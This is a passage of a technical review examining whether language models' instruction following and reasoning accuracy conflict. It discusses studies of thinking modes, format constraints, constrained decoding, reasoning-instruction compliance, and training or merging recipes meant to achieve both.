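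Even the largest loss could be due to chance. For Qwen3-1.7B, about 45 prompts changed from fail to pass and 64 from pass to fail, a gap of 19. If each of these 109 prompts had been equally likely to change in either direction, the gap would have a standard deviation of √109, or about 10.

Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 kinds of demand by how thinking affected compliance. Thinking mostly improved compliance with five "Planning" demands, which require a model to keep track of the whole answer, for example to write at least 300 words or to use a certain letter fewer than six times. It consistently reduced compliance with nine "Precision" demands, which a single slip can break, including bans on commas, answers entirely in lowercase and exact closing phrases. The effect on the remaining 11 kinds had no consistent direction.

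On average, thinking raised the pass rate on Planning demands by 5.3 points and lowered it on Precision demands by 8.5. Precision demands include exact endings, so the cover letter that thinking improved was not typical, at least for Qwen3.

The two averages overstate the contrast because Senthil Kumar used the same results to form the groups. Four Hunyuan models from Tencent are a fairer test because they weren't used to form the groups. In all four, thinking improved results on Planning demands by 10.6 to 20.1 points and worsened them on Precision demands by 5.3 to 9.6 points. Their overall pass rates stayed level or rose by up to 3.3 points. Whether thinking improves compliance overall therefore depends on the model and the mix of demands in the test.

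Much of the loss on Precision demands comes from changes in the length of the final answer, since longer answers give the model more chances to make a mistake. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss is only about two points. Thinking still causes the length-related loss, because it changes the length, but this can happen without the reasoning interfering with the model's understanding of the demand.

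Thinking also doesn't guarantee success on Planning demands. In one case, Qwen3-4B had to write a rubric for evaluating an employee, using the letter "i" fewer than six times. It reasoned at length about the letters in its headings and ended its answer with a note that the count was five, but the rubric contained 69.

Some of the changed outcomes may have little to do with thinking. Dong and colleagues found that harmless rewording also changes whether a model passes an IFEval prompt, and another of Senthil Kumar's experiments suggests that many outcomes are fragile. For prompts that the model passed in only one mode, Senthil Kumar copied its internal activity on the prompt from the passing mode into the failing one and regenerated the answer. This restored compliance in 32% to 58% of the Precision cases and 14% to 40% of the Planning cases, depending on the model's size. Which layer or component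 was copied made little difference.

Senthil Kumar concludes that the processing of the prompt contains information that can often restore compliance with Precision demands. But in a model like Qwen3, later tokens can't affect the activity at earlier ones, and the signal that turns thinking off comes after the prompt, so the copied activity should have been practically identical to the activity it replaced. More likely, many of these answers were borderline, and tiny numerical differences between runs changed the outcome.

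### Demands taken from a model's own answers

Some demands make a problem harder, such as a ten-word limit on a long proof. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using only demands that a model had already met.

The researchers first gave each model problems with no demands on how to answer and kept the ones it solved. From each correct answer, they derived five demands, on its length, keywords, style, method and structure. For instance, if an answer had 20 sentences, a demand might be to write at least 18. They then added the demands to the problem and ran the model again. The model could in principle succeed by repeating its first answer, since that answer was correct and met the demands.

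Qi and colleagues tested 21 models on mathematics, programming and questions that require combining several facts. This table shows the percentage of previously solved problems that six of the models still solved.

| Model | Mathematics | Combining facts | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
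| Qwen3-32B | 91.3 | 73.9 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.5 | 58.4 | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |

In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to solve a school math problem about crabs while writing at least 18 sentences, avoiding the word "metal", and following a given method and style. It correctly calculated that the three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but then added these up to 86 instead of 122.

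However, the demands caused only part of the loss. Selecting only the problems a model solved includes some it solved partly by luck, and it will fail some of those after almost any change to the prompt. To test the effect of prompt length, Qi and colleagues reworded mathematics problems at greater length without adding demands. On average, six models still solved 94.6% of the reworded problems, compared with 89.4% of the problems with demands. Qi and colleagues call the loss from rewording negligible, but it is about half of the total loss, so the demands themselves lowered accuracy in mathematics by about five points.

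Qi and colleagues required models to include between one and 16 keywords in their answers to mathematics problems. Most of the drop in accuracy came with the first five keywords. Across the whole range, eight models included more than 94% of the required keywords on average but solved only 84% of the problems.

Qi and colleagues also read 50 failed answers and found two main kinds of error. In some, the reasoning went wrong, as in the crab problem. In others, the model found the right solution but broke a requirement of the task. For example, one programming problem specified the function's name, and an added demand required the word "close" in a function or variable name. Gemini 2.5 Flash put "close" in the function's name, so the name no longer matched the one specified. In mathematics, models that write a chain of thought were more prone to this second kind of error. Part of the measured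 loss therefore comes from failing to follow the original instructions rather than from faulty reasoning.

In failed mathematics answers, the models paid more attention to the added constraints than they did in successful ones, especially towards the end. Li and colleagues linked failures to too little attention, but they studied cases where the model broke a constraint rather than failed the problem. Both findings could be right, because too little attention to the constraints could make a model break them while too much could make it fail the problem. Neither team altered the attention to see whether the outcome changed, so it could also be a symptom, since a model that is already failing may attend more to the constraints.

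### The dispute over output formats

Software developers often ask for answers in JSON so that other programs can read them. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that such formats significantly reduced models' reasoning ability. They singled out constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format. The effect depended on the task, and they also reported that constrained decoding can improve classification.

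Kurt disputed the three sets of tests behind this conclusion in *Say What You Mean* (November 2024). Kurt wrote for .txt, which sells structured-output software and so has a stake in the dispute. A central objection was that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained runs differed in more than the constraint.

Later experiments measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, using four formats. In the six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6 points and raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2%. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for the format, whether or not the model complied.

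Requiring a format may lower accuracy partly because it shortens the model's working. In 71% of comparisons, the formatted answer was shorter than the free one. Correct answers became wrong most often when the format made a response much shorter or much longer. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format recovered most of the lost accuracy. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average when Lee and colleagues merely asked for a format.

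Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and argue that enforcement can't hurt under certain conditions. Suppose that a model has finished reasoning and that the correct answer fits the format. Let p be the probability that the model gives this answer, and let Z be the product, over the answer's tokens, of the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step. With constrained decoding, the probability of the correct answer becomes:

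p / Z

Since Z is at most 1, the probability can't fall. For example, suppose a one-token answer has a 60% chance of being correct, a 20% chance of being wrong but permitted, and a 20% chance of being in the wrong format. Blocking answers in the wrong format raises the chance of a correct answer to 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%.

In one of their tests, Qwen3-1.7B had to join the last letters of several names. With the same prompt and reasoning, constrained decoding of the final answer raised its accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1%. Part of such gains comes from the scoring, which counts an answer as wrong if the program can't extract it. Constrained decoding also guaranteed the format of the answer only. If the format applies to the reasoning too, blocking tokens can change the reasoning for better or worse, which may explain the small loss from enforcement that Lee and colleagues found.

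The amount a model has to fit into the format also matters. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) used a 1,774-character prompt that required a JSON response with separate fields for known values, the approach, verified steps and the answer. On hard competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% without JSON and 88.7% with it, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Equally detailed instructions without JSON lowered Haiku's score only to 80.7%.

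Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same Haiku model, but their format needed only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Much of the loss in Fan's experiment came from responses that reached the token limit before they were complete, but GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when the limit was high enough to avoid this. When the models reasoned freely before writing JSON, Haiku recovered 80% of its loss and GPT-4o-mini recovered 87%.

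Fan concludes that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's spare capacity. *The Constraint Tax*, a 2026 paper, makes a similar argument about models with fewer than three billion parameters, which may produce a valid format with a wrong answer. The idea is plausible but hard to test. Sonnet and Haiku had almost the same accuracy without JSON, so the only evidence that they differ in spare capacity is the accuracy they lost with JSON, which is what the difference is supposed to explain. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

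### Instructions about the reasoning itself

A user may also want to control how a model reasons, for example to keep costs down or to read the reasoning in another language. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested such control with 300 mathematics and science questions, each paired with one demand, such as a word limit, a certain language or no commas. Six open reasoning models received each question twice, once with the demand applied to the reasoning and once with it applied to the visible response.

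On average, the six models followed 57.3% of the instructions in their responses but only 15.6% in their reasoning. The best model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, followed 25.0% in its reasoning. None of the models ever reasoned in JSON or entirely in capitals when told to. A model can therefore follow an instruction in its response without following it in its reasoning.

Models tended to be more accurate on the sources of questions where they more often followed instructions in their reasoning. The correlation averaged 0.78 and was calculated separately for each model across five sources, ranging from school exercises to the AIME competition. But the models both followed instructions and answered correctly more often on easy questions. Difficulty alone could produce the correlation, so it doesn't show that following instructions in the reasoning leads to better answers.

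Kwon and colleagues adjusted for the length of the reasoning, and the correlations stayed positive, but some became much weaker. DeepSeek-R1's, for example, fell from 0.39 to 0.10. All of these figures are very imprecise because there are only five points per model.

They also gave models a second attempt after telling them that their reasoning had broken the demand. Compliance rose by 16.6 points on average and accuracy improved too, though the accuracy gain may have come from having another chance at the problem. In contrast, fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning edited to obey the demands raised compliance from 11% to 27% but lowered accuracy from 77% to 73%. Further fine-tuning raised compliance to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%. Kwon and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, since the training questions differed from those in the test, so obedience itself may not have caused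 it.

### Why interference may not appear across models

Suppose that interference costs every model c points on IFEval and d points on MuSR. If a is a model's general ability, its scores are a − c and a − d. Subtracting a constant doesn't change how scores vary together, so:

Cov(a − c, a − d) = Var(a)

The covariance stays positive however much interference lowers the scores. If interference affects stronger models less, the covariance increases, because those models gain an extra advantage on both tests.

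Thinking before answering could lower the covariance if only some models did it. Suppose that half of them do, and that it costs three points on IFEval and adds five on MuSR. By the rule for an omitted characteristic, thinking then contributes:

(−3) × 5 × 0.25 = −3.75

If the scores have standard deviations of 20 and 6 points, this lowers the correlation by about 3.75 / (20 × 6), or 0.03. These figures are invented. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, written reasoning would contribute nothing to this drop, because the models wrote nothing before answering MuSR questions.

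Interference in the other direction also has little chance to occur in these tests. MuSR questions have no word limits or required keywords, and most IFEval requests need little multi-step reasoning. A model could lose a lot of accuracy whenever a prompt combines such constraints with multi-step reasoning and still do well on both tests.

Qi and colleagues' results show that constraints can interfere strongly with reasoning even when models that follow instructions better also tend to reason better. All 21 models failed some problems after the researchers added demands. Yet the correlation between the models' IFEval scores and their average accuracy without added demands is about 0.85, calculated from the published figures. It is still about 0.74 without the smallest model, which did badly on both.

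Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, found a similar pattern with instructions that conflict with a familiar task. For example, they told Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, or to give twice the correct answer to an arithmetic problem. On one reading test, the smallest model still chose the right option, despite the instruction, for 95.7% of the questions it had answered correctly under normal instructions, compared with 4.2% for the largest model. On one set of arithmetic problems, the smallest model's accuracy under normal instructions was 27.0% and the largest model's was 93.6%, and the largest also followed the conflicting instruction more often. A familiar task can therefore interfere with an instruction within a single answer, even while task accuracy and instruction following improve together across models.

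## Can one model be trained to do both well?

In most published attempts, a better training recipe has made a model follow instructions much more closely while lowering its reasoning accuracy by at most a few points. The larger losses from earlier recipes therefore seem to come mainly from how developers trained the models. If the two abilities conflicted, a new recipe could reduce the loss in one only by increasing the loss in the other. But most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers measured reasoning mainly with mathematics and science problems rather than the MuSR benchmark.

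### Adding demands one at a time

In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) tried to make reasoning models follow instructions better without having a stronger model write or judge the answers. They started with about 3,000 ordinary requests and had GPT-4o write five demands for each. A program can check some of these demands, such as answering in JSON. Others, such as imitating a certain author, are "soft" and need judgement.

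Each request then became five training prompts. The first contained one demand, and each later one added another. This gives a model easier prompts that it can succeed on early in training. When Ren and colleagues trained only on the prompts with all five demands, their main model scored four points lower on IFEval.

The same sequence of prompts provides the reward for soft demands. In one example, a prompt is to analyse a quarrel between two characters, Kathy and Sue, and the next prompt adds a demand to impose a time limit on the events. The answer to the prompt with this demand places the quarrel within a single week, while the other answer mentions no time limit. Ren and colleagues assume that only the first answer meets the demand, so they get a labelled pair without anyone having to judge it. Some labels are wrong, because an answer can meet a demand by accident, but the labels agreed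 closely with human judgements.

A small model learns from such pairs to estimate the probability that an answer meets a soft demand. The reward for an answer is the average over all its demands. For example, if an answer meets one checkable demand, breaks another and has an 80% chance of meeting a soft one, its reward is:

(1 + 0 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.6

The training data also included 6,430 mathematics and science problems, almost a third of the total, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. These are the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model trained by distillation:

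| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 56.7 | 65.8 |
| IFEval, loose | 61.7 | 71.7 |
| ComplexBench | 55.2 | 60.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 51.2 | 49.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 38.7 | 36.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.1 | 56.2 |
| BBEH (a harder successor to BBH) | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| FOLIO (logic in everyday language) | 69.5 | 71.9 |

The average of the six reasoning scores was 52.0% both before and after the training. Both AIME scores fell, though, and they also fell in a second model, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B that Ren and colleagues had first taught to reason. Each of the four drops was less than three points, but the fact that all four scores fell suggests that the training may really weaken performance on the hardest mathematics.

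IFEval is a rather easy test for this method because the training used similar kinds of demand. The 5.5-point gain on ComplexBench is more convincing, since Ren and colleagues chose that test for demands that differ from those in training. They also trained reasoning models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, whose strict IFEval scores rose by about 16 and 9 points respectively. However, they compared reasoning scores only for the two 7-billion-parameter models.

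The mathematics and science problems may have offset some damage from the compliance training, and Ren and colleagues didn't run a version without them. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what compliance training does by itself, but it does show that training on both kinds of data can produce one model with both skills.

### Correcting only the first mistake

In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) worked on a harder kind of compliance, in which the instructions apply to the reasoning itself. They used the six kinds of instruction in ReasonIF, such as word limits and reasoning in JSON. Open models rarely follow these instructions.

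Suppose that a prompt tells the model to reason in Chinese and answer in English. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes a response, and its reasoning begins in English.
2. An editor finds the first violation and replaces as little text as possible, here with the start of a Chinese sentence. The editor is a simple program for some demands and GPT-5 for others.
3. The model continues from the corrected text. If it breaks the demand again, for instance by also writing the answer in Chinese, the editor makes another small correction.
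4. Once the whole response complies, training makes the corrected words more likely at the points where the model went wrong. If ten rounds of editing aren't enough, the researchers discard the response.

Corrections average fewer than two tokens. The model isn't trained to imitate the rest of the response, and a penalty discourages it from changing how it would normally continue after a correction. In the offline version, the researchers collect all the corrections before training. In the online version, they keep collecting new ones from the model as it improves.

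They compared both versions with three alternatives, all starting from Qwen3-32B. IMO-AnswerBench contains 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems that none of the training used.

| Training | ReasonIF compliance (%) | Compliance with new kinds of demand (%) | IMO-AnswerBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| Online edits | 97 | 34 | 59 |
| Offline edits | 87 | 68 | 57 |
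| Reinforcement learning on compliance | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Supervised tuning on GPT-5's responses | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| Supervised tuning on the model's own edited responses | 40 | 5 | 61 |

Training the model to copy GPT-5's full responses made it nearly as compliant as online editing did, but lowered its mathematics accuracy by 18 points. Online editing lowered accuracy by only two points, which is within the range of chance for 400 problems, so compliance doesn't require the larger loss. Supervised tuning doesn't cause the loss by itself, since tuning on the model's own edited responses didn't lower accuracy. This again suggests that the cause is imitating another model's text.

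The offline edits and the last row of the table use the same responses and differ mainly in which tokens the model learns to reproduce. If a 5,000-token response contains ten corrections of two tokens each, the corrections make up 0.4% of the text, so learning to reproduce all of it teaches the model mostly what it would have written anyway. Training on the corrections alone raised compliance from 40% to 87%, though accuracy was four points lower.

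Reinforcement learning on compliance preserved accuracy, but a model learns nothing this way from a prompt if all its responses to it fail. Qwen3-32B, for example, never reasoned in JSON before or after reinforcement learning. An edit can show a model what to write even if the model has never succeeded.

Yakovleva and colleagues removed the demands when they tested mathematics, so the accuracy scores show that training left the model's ability intact, but not whether it can solve olympiad problems while reasoning in JSON. They also tested accuracy for only one of their two starting models. With online edits, the other model, from Nvidia's Nemotron family, reached 96% compliance, but we don't know how the training affected its accuracy.

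The skill also transferred only partly. The online version, which did best on the six trained kinds of demand, complied with only 34% of demands of new kinds. In another experiment, the researchers used the same method to teach Qwen3-32B to draft an answer, review it against the user's demands and revise it if necessary. Accuracy on single IFEval demands rose from 85% to 96% for the three kinds used in training, but fell from 93% to 91% for other kinds. The model detected and revised only 18% of its faulty drafts, and 62% of those revisions worked, so it fixed about 11% of the faulty drafts.

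### Merging two models

If two models have the same architecture, developers can combine their parameters without further training. The simplest way is to move part of the way from one model to the other:

merged model = model A + α × (model B − model A)

The result is model A at α = 0 and model B at α = 1. If no single set of parameters could support both reasoning and compliance, the models in between should improve at one only by getting worse at the other.

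In *RAIN-Merging*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a more careful version. They took the difference between an instruction-tuned model and its base model and added part of it to a reasoning model. They first removed the parts of the difference that would disturb the markers separating the reasoning from the answer. Then they gave more weight to the parts of the network that direct attention to the instructions. The table gives scores for the instruction-tuned model, the reasoning model and the merged model. The mathematics score combines six benchmarks.

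| Models | IFEval: instruct / reasoning / merged (%) | Mathematics: instruct / reasoning / merged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 36.8 / 39.0 / 41.6 | 31.8 / 41.6 / 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 70.4 / 55.5 / 63.2 | 47.3 / 64.8 / 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 68.6 / 58.4 / 63.8 | 35.6 / 60.2 / 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 79.9 / 71.4 / 76.7 | 52.7 / 72.3 / 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 78.6 / 76.5 / 77.3 | 52.4 / 68.0 / 75.7 |

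The merged models beat the reasoning models on both tests at every size. But four of the five merged models still scored below the instruction-tuned model on IFEval, so merging didn't fully restore compliance. The largest model's IFEval gain was only about four prompts.

Huang and colleagues chose the weights using 365 examples based on IFEval, so IFEval again resembles the data used to develop the method. But scores also rose at every model size on three other compliance tests, including ComplexBench. When the researchers instead used the same examples to tune the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with supervised training, its IFEval score rose almost as much, to 62.5%, while its mathematics score fell by two points.

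They also tested that size on MathIF, which requires a model to solve a problem and meet explicit demands in the same response:

| Model | Met every demand (%) | Solved the problem (%) | Did both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 48.8 | 41.0 | 19.8 |
| Reasoning | 25.9 | 53.8 | 12.6 |
| Merged | 35.1 | 54.8 | 20.5 |

This is one of the few tests of a remedy that measure both skills at once. The merged model did both far more often than the reasoning model, but it beat the instruction-tuned model by only three prompts out of 420. Merging balanced the two skills more evenly, but about four out of five responses still failed on at least one of them.

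Huang and colleagues also found that instruction tuning and reasoning training change a model's parameters in nearly unrelated directions, which they take as a sign that the skills interfere little. This is weak evidence by itself, and weaker than the test scores, because two random directions are also nearly unrelated when a model has billions of parameters.

Merging can also undo damage from later tuning. In *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tuned OpenThinker-7B on summaries that contained no reasoning. The model stopped reasoning altogether, and its average score on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and IFBench fell from 46.9% to 20.0%. The researchers then merged the tuned model with the original, using the largest α at which the merged model still reasoned on every prompt in a small trial set. The average recovered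 to 45.0%, and the merged model still wrote better summaries than the original.

The average doesn't show how much of the recovery was in compliance. The method also misses some losses, because it only checks whether a model reasons at all. Olmo 3 7B kept reasoning after the same tuning, so the method didn't change the tuned model, and the three-point loss in its average score remained.

### Combining rewards and training stages

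A developer can also reward several qualities during reinforcement learning, either together or one after another. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade models show why it can be misleading to judge a trade-off from a single stage. These are scores for the eight-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without thinking:

| Stage | IFEval (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised tuning | 70.8 | 83.6 |
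| After reinforcement learning on human preferences | 50.1 | 86.1 |
| Final model | 90.2 | 89.5 |

In the first two rows, compliance falls by 21 points as mathematics improves, which looks like a severe trade-off. Wang and colleagues suggest that the preference training rewarded qualities people like, even when those qualities conflicted with strict demands. The later stages more than reversed the loss in compliance and improved mathematics further.

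For versions that always think, they used a reward that combines compliance with the quality of the answer:

- 0 if the answer breaks any demand
- 1 + q if it meets them all

The value of q lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when a preference model rates the answer above the others for the same prompt. A good answer therefore earns more than a useless one if both meet every demand, but any answer that breaks a demand earns nothing. This stage caused minor losses on reasoning tests, but later training in mathematics and programming recovered most of them.

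Developers can also train several skills in a single stage. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes a stage that mixed science questions, tool use and answers in a required format. Nvidia saw no declines on its benchmarks, and scores on MMLU-Pro and IFBench improved.

In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) instead trained two small Qwen models on instruction following, general conversation and mathematics in turn. Their method records how each stage changes the parameters, then weakens later changes that point in the opposite direction. The average score across the three areas was about one point higher than with the best alternative recipe. The small gain could mean that the stages conflicted little, or that the method removed only part of the conflict.

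Some recipes still cause small losses. The last stage of Qwen3-32B's training, for example, lowered its AIME and LiveCodeBench scores by two to three points with thinking on. But according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the same stage improved both instruction following and mathematics with thinking off, raising IFEval by 4.8 points and AIME by 2.5.

None of these recipes rewards a single answer for being both correct and compliant. Ren and colleagues, for example, reward correctness on some prompts and compliance on others, while Wang and colleagues combine compliance with human preference. Rewarding an answer for both solving the problem and meeting every demand would train models directly for what MathIF measures.

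### Deciding when to reason

The loss of compliance that Li and colleagues found when models reason before answering doesn't come from training, so they looked for remedies that leave the model's parameters unchanged. They tried four:

- **Worked examples:** the prompt includes three or four corrected examples of typical failures.
- **Self-reflection:** the model reviews its reasoning and answer, then revises the answer if necessary.
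- **Self-selection:** the model reads the instruction and decides whether to reason.
- **A classifier:** a separate model, trained for each model under test, predicts whether reasoning will improve compliance.

These are the average IFEval scores of 13 models, calculated from the published results:

| Method | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|
| Answering without reasoning | 63.8 |
| Reasoning every time | 58.2 |
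| Reasoning, with worked examples | 49.3 |
| Reasoning, with self-reflection | 62.4 |
| Self-selection | 57.5 |
| Classifier | 63.1 |

The classifier was the most consistent remedy, but on average it only returned the models to about the level they reached without reasoning. Only three of the 13 models did better with it than without reasoning. The classifier was also trained on half of the benchmark's prompts and tested on the other half, so it might do worse on requests unlike the benchmark's.

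Self-reflection helped some models more. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 57.7% to 74.3%, well above its 63.6% without reasoning. But self-reflection hurt some of the weakest models and lowered most models' scores on ComplexBench, which has more complicated instructions. Self-selection improved every model on ComplexBench but did little on IFEval, partly because models often chose to reason when they didn't need to.

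In principle, a model that thinks only when it helps could score higher than one that always or never thinks. In Senthil Kumar's experiment, Qwen3-1.7B passed 62.5% of IFEval prompts without thinking and another 8.3% only with thinking. A classifier that always chose the right setting would therefore have scored 70.8%. No classifier could achieve all of that gain, because some outcomes change by chance.

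Li and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were correct. If a request combines a difficult problem with a word limit, turning reasoning off might keep the answer within the limit but make it wrong. Selective reasoning can therefore avoid the interference on simple requests, but this doesn't show that a model can reason and follow instructions in the same answer.

### What would show an unavoidable trade-off?

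To show that the abilities themselves conflict, researchers would have to fix the model's size, the training compute and the number of tokens allowed per answer. Under those limits, let F(c) be the best reasoning score that any training recipe can reach with compliance of at least c. If F stays flat up to the highest achievable compliance, there is no trade-off. If F falls, its slope measures how much the best possible reasoning score drops as the required compliance rises.

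In a small example from Yakovleva and colleagues, the three best combinations of compliance and accuracy were 40% and 61%, 64% and 60%, and 97% and 59%. No other recipe they tried beat any of these on both measures, so they form a frontier. It is almost flat, with accuracy falling about two points as compliance rises 57. Copying GPT-5 gave 92% and 43%, well below the third combination in accuracy and slightly below it in compliance. The trade-off would have looked severe to a researcher who tried only that recipe.

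This frontier covers only the recipes that the researchers tried, and a new recipe can only push it outwards. One recipe that does well on both tests is therefore enough to refute a supposed trade-off, while supporting one takes many serious attempts that all fail at the same boundary. If a merged model improves on both tests, the original reasoning model wasn't at the frontier, but a real trade-off could still begin further out.

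*The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) merged Qwen3 models that answer directly with versions that think first, in many proportions, and plotted accuracy on AIME against the number of tokens used. Some merged models were more accurate than the thinking model and gave shorter answers. Researchers could trace such a curve by plotting accuracy against compliance instead of length, though merging is only one way to produce a model that does both.

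A stronger test would train many copies of one base model with the same compute, varying the share of compliance data from none to all. It should include copying, reinforcement learning and edits, and repeat each run to measure how much scores vary by chance. The compliance test should use unfamiliar demands, and the reasoning test should include MuSR with written answers. Suppose the best reasoning specialist scores 80% on reasoning and the best compliance specialist scores 85% on compliance. A mixed model that scored 79% and 84% would suggest that any trade-off is small. If every mixed model that reached 84% on compliance scored below 70% on reasoning, a conflict would be much more plausible.

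Even then, the cause might be limited compute, because training one skill leaves less time to train the other. Researchers could check this by training the mixed models for longer. If the gap closed, the two skills would only be competing for training time. If it stayed the same with more training but shrank in larger models, the likely cause would be limited capacity, and the trade-off would be real for small models but not for large ones.
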